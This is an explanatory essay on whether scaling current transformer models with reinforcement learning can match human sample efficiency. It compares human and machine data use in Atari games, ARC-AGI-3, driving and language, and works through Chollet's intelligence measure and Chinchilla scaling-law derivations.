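# Can scaling current AI architectures with reinforcement learning reach human-level sample efficiency?

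## What is sample efficiency, and how do today's models learn?

Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers use it to compare algorithms. It has also become central to the debate over whether current AI models, made larger and trained better, can learn as much as a person does from equally little experience.

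Video games show why that argument is hard to settle. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned Atari games from the images on the screen. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the DQN practiced each game for about 924 hours, compared with about two for a professional gamer. On one of the games, Frostbite, it still ended below a tenth of the human level. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, compares better with people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The people were members of the public who had never seen the games.

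So the DQN used hundreds of times as much experience as the person, while Astra used about half as much. But the DQN had no prior training, whereas Astra had already trained on a large part of what people have written when it played its first game.

### Where the count begins

Let $N(\theta)$ be the number of samples a learner has used when its performance on a task first reaches a threshold $\theta$. A sample may be a labelled picture, a token of text (a word or part of a word) or one step of a game. A learner with a smaller $N(\theta)$ than another is more sample-efficient at that threshold. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, took these numbers from published training curves and found that sample efficiency on Atari games had been doubling roughly every 10 to 18 months.

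Other researchers fix the amount of experience and compare performance. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) compares programs by their scores after 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. The two methods can rank learners differently, since a program that leads after two hours may trail after two hundred. A fixed performance threshold is more natural for comparisons with people, because the question is how much experience a learner needs to become as good as a person. However, $N(\theta)$ is undefined for a learner that never gets that good.

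Either way the answer depends on where the counting starts, and writers on AI often slide between three quantities.

One way to measure sample efficiency is to count all the data a learner needs from a blank start. For the DQN, this is all 924 hours. For a language model, it is all the training data, and for a person, it is everything since birth. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counts this way in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which compares the words a person meets before adulthood with the far larger number of tokens in a leading model's training data. But nobody is born blank, because evolution has shaped the brain, and people disagree about how much of a model's training should be left out of the count for that reason.

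Another measure is the data needed to add one skill to a learner that already has many. A programmer can pick up another language with a manual and a few weeks of work. For a model, the equivalent is the number of new demonstrations, practice tasks and attempts its developers must supply. People can easily compare one learner's added skill with another's learning from scratch by mistake. For example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and a self-driving system needs vastly more, but the 20 hours leave out the teenager's sixteen years of watching things move. Patel includes those years and still finds a large gap.

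Finally, action efficiency is how few moves a learner needs to master a new interactive task. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the puzzle games, counts only commands that affect the state of the game, not reasoning steps, tool calls or retries inside the model. A model can therefore use few moves but a lot of computation. Astra's most thorough run over 55 games, in the setup that helped it most, cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

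A learner that needs a lot of data when it starts from scratch can still learn a new environment quickly. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of learner on the same simple games. Thirty-two people played in a brain scanner, seeing objects only as coloured squares, so they couldn't tell a key from an enemy by its appearance. Two conventional game-learning programs learned by adjusting their weights as they practised. Eight reasoning models (language models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer) played through text, with no change to their weights. The reasoning models took a similar number of moves to people to reach a first win, while the conventional programs needed orders of magnitude more.

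Two things weaken the match. The reasoning models were given general hints about games of this type in their prompt. They also won fewer levels than people did (11% to 65%, depending on the model, against 75%), and the count of moves to the first win excludes levels a player never won.

### Chollet's definition

A fair measure of how efficiently a system learns has to account for what it already knows. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) tries to build this into a definition of intelligence. Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet instead defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills" at tasks that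 are valuable and involve uncertainty and adaptation. Priors are whatever the learner knows or assumes before it meets the task.

The formal version, with the notation slightly simplified, is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The average runs over a chosen range of tasks $T$. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on doing so. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the learner up to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. The numerator of the fraction is the generalization difficulty, $GD$, which measures how far the solution has to go beyond what would have been enough in training, given what the learner started with. The denominator contains the priors $P$ and the experience $E$. A learner scores highly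 if it does well on hard, unfamiliar tasks with few priors and little experience.

Chollet measures all three in terms of program length. Let $H(S)$ be the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and $H(S \mid L_0)$ the length of what remains to be written if the learner's starting state comes free. Then

$$P_T = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)}$$

If the shortest solution takes 1,000 bits and the learner's starting knowledge leaves only 400 to be found, its priors are 0.6, the share of the solution it already has. Experience is measured similarly, with each new piece of data counted by how much it could shorten the part still missing, so repetition and noise add nothing. Sample efficiency, by contrast, counts every sample, whether or not it contained anything new.

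Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. In practice, Chollet recommends comparing only learners that have similar priors and can master the same range of tasks, and comparing them at a fixed skill threshold.

That last condition is hard to apply to language models. Chollet's formula counts only relevant knowledge as a prior, so even a vast store of irrelevant knowledge has almost no effect on a learner's score. Trillions of tokens of training text would therefore greatly lower a model's score for writing a routine Python script, but perhaps hardly affect its score on a game unlike anything in the text. Scoring the model on the game requires knowing how much the text revealed about it, which is very hard to measure.

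Test designers try to avoid this by limiting the role of prior knowledge. The ARC-AGI-3 games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and assume only basic notions such as objects, simple geometry and gravity. Players still draw on other knowledge. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) had people think aloud as they played and compared their reports with the records of AI agents. Analogies to things outside the game appeared in 37 of 144 successful human playthroughs and 26 of 119 successful AI ones. One person took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one agent recognized a version of the electronic puzzle Lights Out. The similar rates suggest that people and AI agents both use prior knowledge, but don't show that they have the same amount of it.

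Comparisons of sample efficiency can also unfairly favor people. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) estimates that on the game StarPilot, a network of the ideal size trained from scratch would need about 10,000 times as many interactions as a person, but cautions that the comparison is not really fair. Much of the difficulty is in learning to pick out basic shapes on the screen, which people can do long before they play.

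### How developers make a current model

Nearly all leading models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of near-identical blocks. In each block an operation called attention lets every token draw on the ones before it. From each token's vector the network computes three more: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query of token $t$ with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

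$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and softmax makes the weights add up to one. Attention lets a pronoun pick up information from the noun it refers to, even hundreds of words back. A second, simpler network in each block then processes every position separately, and after the last block the model gives a probability for each possible next token. Engineers keep changing the details. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that is still a stack of transformer blocks, but splits the simpler network into many "experts" and sends each token through only some of them.

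At the outset the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine all these computations, are random. Pre-training gives them useful values. The model receives a very large body of text and other data and has to predict each token from those before it. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states the objective, training looks for the weights $w$ that maximize

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

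where $x$ is a sequence drawn from the data. After each batch of text the training program nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. Grammar, facts and a good deal of programming all help with prediction, so the model acquires them along the way. What comes out is a base model, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, points out the catch: a base model continues a text and does not answer it. Give it a question and it may well add three more.

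Developers fix that with examples of instructions and good responses, which the model learns to imitate, and often with pairs of its own answers that people have ranked. They then use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task and receives a reward for each, and training changes the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Increasingly, a program gives the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, which researchers call verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the procedure for Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers documented every stage. One set of computers generates attempts and another updates the weights, and generating the attempts takes most of the time and energy. The team also removed problems the model solved too often, because it had little left to learn from them.

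After that the weights stay fixed. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of rival research programmes by an AI news site, describes them as "frozen in time". A model in ordinary use can still learn, but only from its current input, which is called in-context learning. If you tell a model that in an invented language the plural of "gorp" is "gorpim" and that of "tal" is "talim", it will give you the plural of "ruk" without any change to its weights. This ability seems to come from pre-training itself, because text is full of local patterns, and a network that picks one up from its first few instances will predict the rest better. In the experiment by Botos and colleagues, the software added every observation and move to the model's input, so late in a game the input contained the whole history, and anything the model had worked out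 about the rules existed only there.

Current models learn in two ways. Training changes their weights, which is slow and takes enormous amounts of data. They also learn from their input, which is fast, but what they learn is lost when the input is gone. The amount of data a model needs when trained from scratch measures the first kind of learning, and the number of actions it needs to learn a new game measures the second. Developers can add a single skill either way, by training the model further or by putting a well-written manual in the prompt.

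Notes can carry some of the fast learning forward. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on text games whose rules run against common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times, using saved records to carry what they learned into the next attempt. The harness, which is the software that passes a model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions, can greatly affect the model's performance. ARC Prize reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept only the notes the model chose to write, and 98.6% at the same effort setting with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

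### The current approach, and four views of it

"The current approach" therefore has to mean a large transformer that is pre-trained on text and other data, then trained with reinforcement learning, and run with tools and notes, rather than the network alone. It includes larger models, better practice tasks and harnesses, and adjustments such as the experts in DeepSeek-V4. It excludes a different basic architecture, as well as any system that learns from its own experience without first learning from human text. A transformer that kept changing its weights after release would be a borderline case, closer to being included if it used the training methods described above.

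People give four different answers. Optimists about scale expect the current approach to reach human-level sample efficiency by itself as models grow and their training improves. Critics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think it will not, because the architecture or the way of learning lacks something that human minds have. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to the publication Transformer. Others argue that a model may still automate a job even if it learns very inefficiently, provided developers can train it in advance on the job's common tasks and spread the cost over billions of uses. The fourth answer is to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel describes this as the leading companies' plan for jobs that are hard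 to train for in advance.

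## How large is the gap between people and models?

By the time a person grows up, a leading model has had something like 50,000 to 500,000 times as much language. The estimate rests on figures in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years make about 105,000 hours, which gives

$$105{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \approx 210 \text{ million words.}$$

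Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is about 50,000 times the person's total, and a hundred trillion is about 500,000 times. Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, but the difference hardly matters at ratios this large.

### Words and the senses

The count above leaves out what people learn through their senses. A child learns the word "hot" mostly from things like radiators and soup, for example. When Patel includes all sensory input, the person's total rises to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If it is 100 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had only 100 times as much data. If it is 10 billion and the model was trained on 100 trillion, the ratio is 10,000.

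The size of the gap depends heavily on how visual input is converted into tokens. Ten to a hundred billion tokens over 18 years is roughly 26 to 260 for each waking second. But neuroscientists estimate that a single human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. If a token takes 16 bits to store, that is 625,000 tokens a second and some 240 trillion by adulthood. By this count, the person has had more data than the model.

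Neither conversion is obviously right. Most of what the eye sends is repetition, and a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 600 million bits and learns almost nothing. Chollet's measure of experience ignores repetition, so it would exclude nearly all of this data. The recount is also uneven because it omits the images, audio and video that leading models train on.

Patel replies to the recount that blind and deaf people may lack skills tied to the missing sense, but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If human intelligence depended on billions of visual tokens, blind people would be at a severe disadvantage. Patel adds that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This point is weaker, since a fluent signer conveys ideas about as fast as a speaker does.

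Deafblind people make it harder to attribute the gap between people and models to the senses. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through words spelled into her hand, and later earned a degree and wrote books. She could still move, touch things, and feel the results of her actions, which a model reading text cannot do. So the amount of sensory data probably explains little of the gap. The kind of experience, which token counts don't measure, may explain more.

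### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours of practice. British learners take longer, averaging 45 hours of lessons and 22 of practice, according to UK driving agency figures cited by the insurer Direct Line. Fifty hours is a reasonable middle value.

The commonly reported figures for self-driving cars are miles driven. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo equates this to more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, at 850,000 miles each, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reports that Tesla's customers had driven 18 billion miles with its driving software by late November 2026, about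 7.2 billion of them in cities. Those customers have to watch the road and take over when necessary.

None of these totals shows how much experience a driving system needed. Waymo's cars could already drive alone when they began logging those 271 million miles. Tesla's counter adds up the mileage that cars report when they park, and doesn't show how much of that driving the company trained on. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the requirement for safe unsupervised driving at 10 billion miles of data. The fleet has since passed that mark, but it was an executive's target that no one had measured. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had covered only 10 million autonomous miles by early December, and it wasn't clear whether that total included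 supervised driving.

An actual training set gives a firmer basis for comparison. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a family of Waymo transformers to predict how vehicles and people in a scene would move and to plan the car's own path. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the distance driven in simulation at tens of billions of miles. The table below uses 10 billion miles and converts all mileages to hours at an assumed 25 miles an hour. The last column adds the learner's 16 earlier years, at 16 waking hours a day, to the 50 hours of practice, for a total of about 93,500 hours.

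| Machine experience counted | Hours | Multiple of 50 hours' practice | Multiple of practice plus 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving in the training set of Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 | 9,000 | 5 |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 11 million | 220,000 | 120 |
| 10 billion simulated miles | 400 million | 8 million | 4,300 |
| Tesla's supervised miles | 720 million | 14 million | 7,700 |

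Patel writes that even with the 16 years included, people need at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla. The bottom two rows fit that estimate, but the gap in the top row is a factor of five.

The figure in the top row is too low, though. The Waymo transformers were given the positions of vehicles, road lines and traffic lights, so the count leaves out the data used to train the car to detect them. Baniodeh and colleagues also tested their models only on recorded and simulated driving, which doesn't establish that any of them could drive across town as safely as a person. They suspect that driving models need so much data because some situations are so rare. People can handle some rare situations without having seen them before, as when a teenager steers around a mattress on the motorway.

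The larger question is whether simulated miles should count. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a second network by reinforcement learning in a simulator where copies of it drove all the cars. It earned a point for reaching its destination, lost one for colliding or leaving the road, and was also penalized for straying from what the first network would have done. The second network went through 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

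If the program's 63 years of simulated experience count, it used 11,000 times as much experience as a human learner gets, which makes it far less sample-efficient than a person. If only its half hour outside simulation counts, it used a hundredth as much and is far more sample-efficient.

It also doesn't drive well yet. Among recorded human traffic, it caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% when trained without the human data and 1.6% for a program that had imitated 52 days of driving. But each scene lasts nine seconds, so 0.7% means a collision roughly every 20 minutes, although the recorded cars couldn't brake or swerve to avoid one. Like the Waymo transformers, it was given the positions of nearby objects and didn't have to work them out from sensor data. The developers of another system, Gigaflow, reported a better simulator result of more than 3 million kilometres between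 incidents, but *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce the system's results with other software and fell short.

A measure of how efficiently an algorithm learns must include simulated driving, because every step provides feedback from rules that somebody built into the simulator. A company that is short of road data has little reason to count it, since for the company it is just cheap computation. Some simulators also draw on a great deal of other data. Waymo (2026) built its newest one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so that engineers could simulate events the fleet had never recorded, such as a tornado. Those videos are similar to the teenager's 16 years of watching things move, so a count that includes one should include the other.

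The size of the gap also depends on the level of driving skill being compared. *Learning to Drive Safely* shows that crash rates are highest when new drivers get their licences, then fall steeply for about six months. Fifty hours of driving is enough for a licence, but experienced drivers have had far more. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by the company's own figures, and a study by American insurers' research institute found 68% fewer crashes overall, as Clubic reports. Some of that advantage may have little to do with learning. Critics cited by Infobae point out that the comparison sets cars with expensive sensors against an ordinary fleet that includes old vehicles and distracted drivers. Still, if the standard is a person with a tenth of a driving lifetime behind them, or 85,000 miles, the human total rises from 50 hours to about 3,400, and the multiples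 in the table's third column shrink by a factor of nearly 70.

### What people bring to a new task

Adding 16 years to the learner's total assumes that those years help. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such background knowledge helps. They built a simple platform game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its structure or the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish quickly.

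| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 |
| Every platform and ladder drawn differently, on the textured background | 7.6 |
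| Plain objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects removed | 20 |

Knowing that keys open doors mattered less than more general assumptions, such as that things that stand out are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of these cues, people wandered almost at random and died about 40 times on average. Many gave up, and some who finished said they had to memorize the game.

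Background knowledge made people about 11 times faster, but that speedup is too small to explain the whole gap. In a smaller game, Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning program that started with no prior knowledge. It needed about 4 million actions with or without the familiar cues, while people needed about 3,000 with them and 6,500 without. Removing the cues therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Even the full elevenfold slowdown would have left people over 100 times faster than the program. But even players of the hardest version knew that things fall down and that the left arrow moves you left, so the experiment didn't measure how people would do without any prior knowledge.

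Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, went at the question from the other side and gave human-like assumptions to a program. Their system, EMPA, takes for granted that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that something may happen when two kinds touch, and that there are conditions for winning and losing. It then looks for the set of rules $g$ that best explains the states $s$ it has seen and the actions $a$ it has taken:

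$$p(g \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid g, a)\, p(g)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the rules predict what happened, and the second measures how plausible they were beforehand. EMPA deliberately brings together objects it hasn't yet observed touching, and plans by simulating what would happen under its current best rules.

These assumptions make the problem much smaller. With ten kinds of object there are about $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games, but identifying one of them takes only about 125 bits of information, or 125 yes-or-no answers if each rules out half of the remaining games. A few hundred well-chosen moves can provide that much information.

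EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, in either direction, on 79 of 90 games. An improved version of the DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one puzzle, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and hadn't finished the rest after a million. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with random moves, EMPA failed badly on games that need a long sequence of steps.

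This is the best evidence that the right priors can produce human-like learning speed. However, EMPA received a list of objects and contacts instead of a picture. Its rules were also written in a subset of the language used to describe the games, so it searched a space built around games of this sort. People don't start with a search space guaranteed to suit the game, and they use the same brain to learn card games and cookery.

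Some of the relevant priors seem to need neither language nor culture. Guimaraes (2025) put people through a virtual version of a maze that mice had explored in an earlier experiment. The two species learned at similar speeds, with similar sudden jumps in performance, and both did better than a DQN and a language model. The mice did this without language, though one maze and two artificial agents are limited evidence.

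### Did evolution do the pre-training?

If mice and people are born with useful priors, evolution may have given them some of what a model learns from trillions of tokens. A fair comparison would then count hundreds of millions of years of ancestors' experience as part of a human's training data, and the gap might disappear or even reverse.

Patel objects that the genome is far too small to carry the results. It has about 3 billion letters, which Patel counts as 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. The objection is stronger than Patel makes it, because each letter is one of only four and needs just two bits, so the whole genome fits into about 750 megabytes. Spread over the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection. A person's connections must therefore get most of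 their detail from experience, as a model's weights do.

But a small prior can still save a lot of experience. EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact take little code, and Tsividis and colleagues put the potential gain in learning efficiency at a thousandfold. The genome has ample room for similar assumptions, as well as a general wiring plan, a rule for changing connections, and a set of innate rewards. It is too small to hold extensive factual knowledge, but evolution may still have produced a much better way to learn, which is roughly what Patel thinks happened. In that case, the gap is real and developers have yet to discover that way of learning.

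### Would a fair comparison close the gap?

Some defenders of current methods conclude from these corrections that most of the gap would vanish in a fair comparison. They argue that the shocking ratios come from comparing people who have years of learning behind them with networks that start from random weights, or a child who can see and touch with a model that can only read. In driving, the network also has to run on a computer that fits in a car and is far less powerful than a brain. Developers have also had little reason to use less data while more text was cheap to collect. A model that starts with rich enough knowledge often picks up a new notation from one example.

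Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, accepts that it is misleading to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data. He proposes a fairer comparison, in which an existing general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in real cars with a little instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. He argues that if one could, somebody would already have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

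Nobody has done this, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the result might be too large for a car's computer and 18 simulated years in rich virtual worlds would cost a lot. Those who think the gap mostly disappears also point to the size problem, and they doubt that the approach would be easier even with the right algorithm. But they concede that a few ideas are still missing, particularly about how to train a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of actions, so that its knowledge carries over to new situations. The two sides are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, since both expect a faithful simulation of a human upbringing to fail today. They disagree about how different a successful algorithm would be from current ones. Waymo's use of a video-trained simulator is a step towards Byrnes's recipe, though the driving program still practises over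 billions of simulated miles.

### The cost of one more skill

Patel argues that even if evolution explains why pre-training needs so much data, it can't explain why a pre-trained model needs so much more to learn one new thing.

Developers buy this extra data from companies such as Mercor and Surge, which hire experts to produce it. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes their job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to prepare market research. The experts write example answers and grading criteria, and explain their reasoning. According to Patel, each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and the industry earns billions of dollars a year. Developers need these demonstrations because reinforcement learning can reward a correct attempt only if the model makes one, and on an unfamiliar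 kind of task it may never do so.

The gap is wider when practice is counted. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. In robotics, Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours, whereas AI models trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still cannot carry out complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines.

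Patel's evidence is mostly about what developers buy, which may be well above the minimum a model needs. Developers want a product that works for every customer's documents, and a few hundred experts supply variety as well as quantity. A trainee who has learned one firm's house style hasn't met that standard. A better test would vary the number of expert examples given to one trained model and find how many it needs to match a trainee after a month in the job. The test would also have to account for skills that a model can learn from a manual in its prompt. Polishing a Word file to a professional standard is harder to teach this way, because much of what the expert knows has never been in a manual.

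## Could larger models or better pre-training close the gap?

Larger models learn more from each token, so increasing model size might close part of the gap. Developers could also get more out of the text they have by training on it repeatedly or generating new text from it. Researchers have roughly measured how much each approach helps.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known measurements come from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper after a model they trained. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the results with the formula

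$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%.

$N$ is the number of parameters, or weights, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can be sure whether "she ordered a" will continue with "coffee" or "taxi". The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having seen only $D$ tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues chose $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ to fit their results. Their value for $a$ was 0.34, so making a model ten times larger divides the second term by about 2.2.

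A language model's loss tracks its ability fairly well. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on a fixed body of test text of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's latest models, with new abilities appearing as the loss fell. Losses measured on different texts aren't comparable. So a reasonable way to estimate how much size can improve sample efficiency is to choose a loss and see how much less data a larger model needs to reach it.

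### What an infinitely large model would save

The formula adds its terms together, so a larger model shrinks the second term but does not change the third. This limits how much data any increase in model size can save.

Suppose a developer starts with a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss for the computation spent on training it. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a model 1% larger gets about 1% less data. The loss is at its lowest when a small shift either way makes no difference, which happens when

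$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{A}{N^a} = \frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{B}{D^b}.$$

Now let the model become infinitely large. The size term vanishes, and the developer can cut the data to some smaller amount $D'$ until the data term has grown enough to bring the loss back to where it was:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^b}.$$

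Solving for the ratio gives

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues reported $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, which makes the saving a factor of 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, that the paper had rounded its constants too coarsely, and that its margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken over 600,000 training runs. The corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a saving of 7.1. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the same formula to its own models and got quite different exponents, 0.283 and 0.435, which also give 8.5.

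In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rounds the figure to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The gap in words is 50,000 to 500,000 times, so even an infinitely large model would leave a gap of at least 5,900 times.

With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the formula predicts that an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens, the amount of language a person encounters, would reach a loss of about 3.6. A model with 70 million parameters could match that loss after training on 1.7 billion tokens. For comparison, the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 124 million parameters, and its stories became incoherent within a few paragraphs.

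### Do brains learn fast because they are big?

Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) with the roughly 5 trillion parameters in leading models. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 20 times larger, and many people who work on language models think this explains much of its sample efficiency. An animal has only one lifetime of data, so evolution would plausibly have favoured a very large network that learns as much as possible from each experience. A company, by contrast, pays for computation and can usually get more text, so it trains fairly small models on enormous amounts of data.

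According to the formula, making a compute-optimal model 20 times larger cuts the data it needs by a factor of 4.1 to 4.5, depending on whose constants one uses. That factor is more than half of what an infinitely large model would achieve.

Experiments on a fixed body of text point the same way. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave models 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be about the number of words a person meets before adulthood, and put no limit on computation. With ordinary settings, larger models soon stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it memorized the text. With better settings the loss kept falling as the models grew, along the curve

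$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the first term is already below 0.04. A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be some 70,000 times larger, and the curve gives it almost nothing more to gain. Nobody has tested the curve at anything like that size, but it would have to bend sharply for the synapse argument to work.

Animal learning is also hard to reconcile with the synapse explanation. The mice that learned a maze about as quickly as people did, in the experiment described earlier, have brains less than a thousandth of the weight of ours. Steven Byrnes finds the explanation coherent but doesn't believe it, partly because brains differ from very large language models in many other ways, including how they store new experience and how their circuits are wired. Size probably helps brains learn, but it can't make them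 thousands of times more sample-efficient unless they already use a learning method that benefits from size far more than today's models do.

### How far to trust the derivation

The factor of 7 to 8.5 applies only to a model that starts out compute-optimal, and most commercial models don't. A company pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it, so it makes sense to train a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, gives an outside estimate that leading models are up to 100 times over-trained in this sense. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture by the head of a chip startup, infers the same figure from a few equations and public prices.

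An over-trained model is too small for its data, so it gains more from growing. If a model has seen $k$ times as much data as is optimal for its size, the saving becomes

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\,k^{\,b}\right)^{1/b}.$$

| Constants from | $a$ | $b$ | Saving from infinite size, compute-optimal start | Saving from infinite size, 100 times over-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 | 140 |
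| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 | 180 |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 | 330 |

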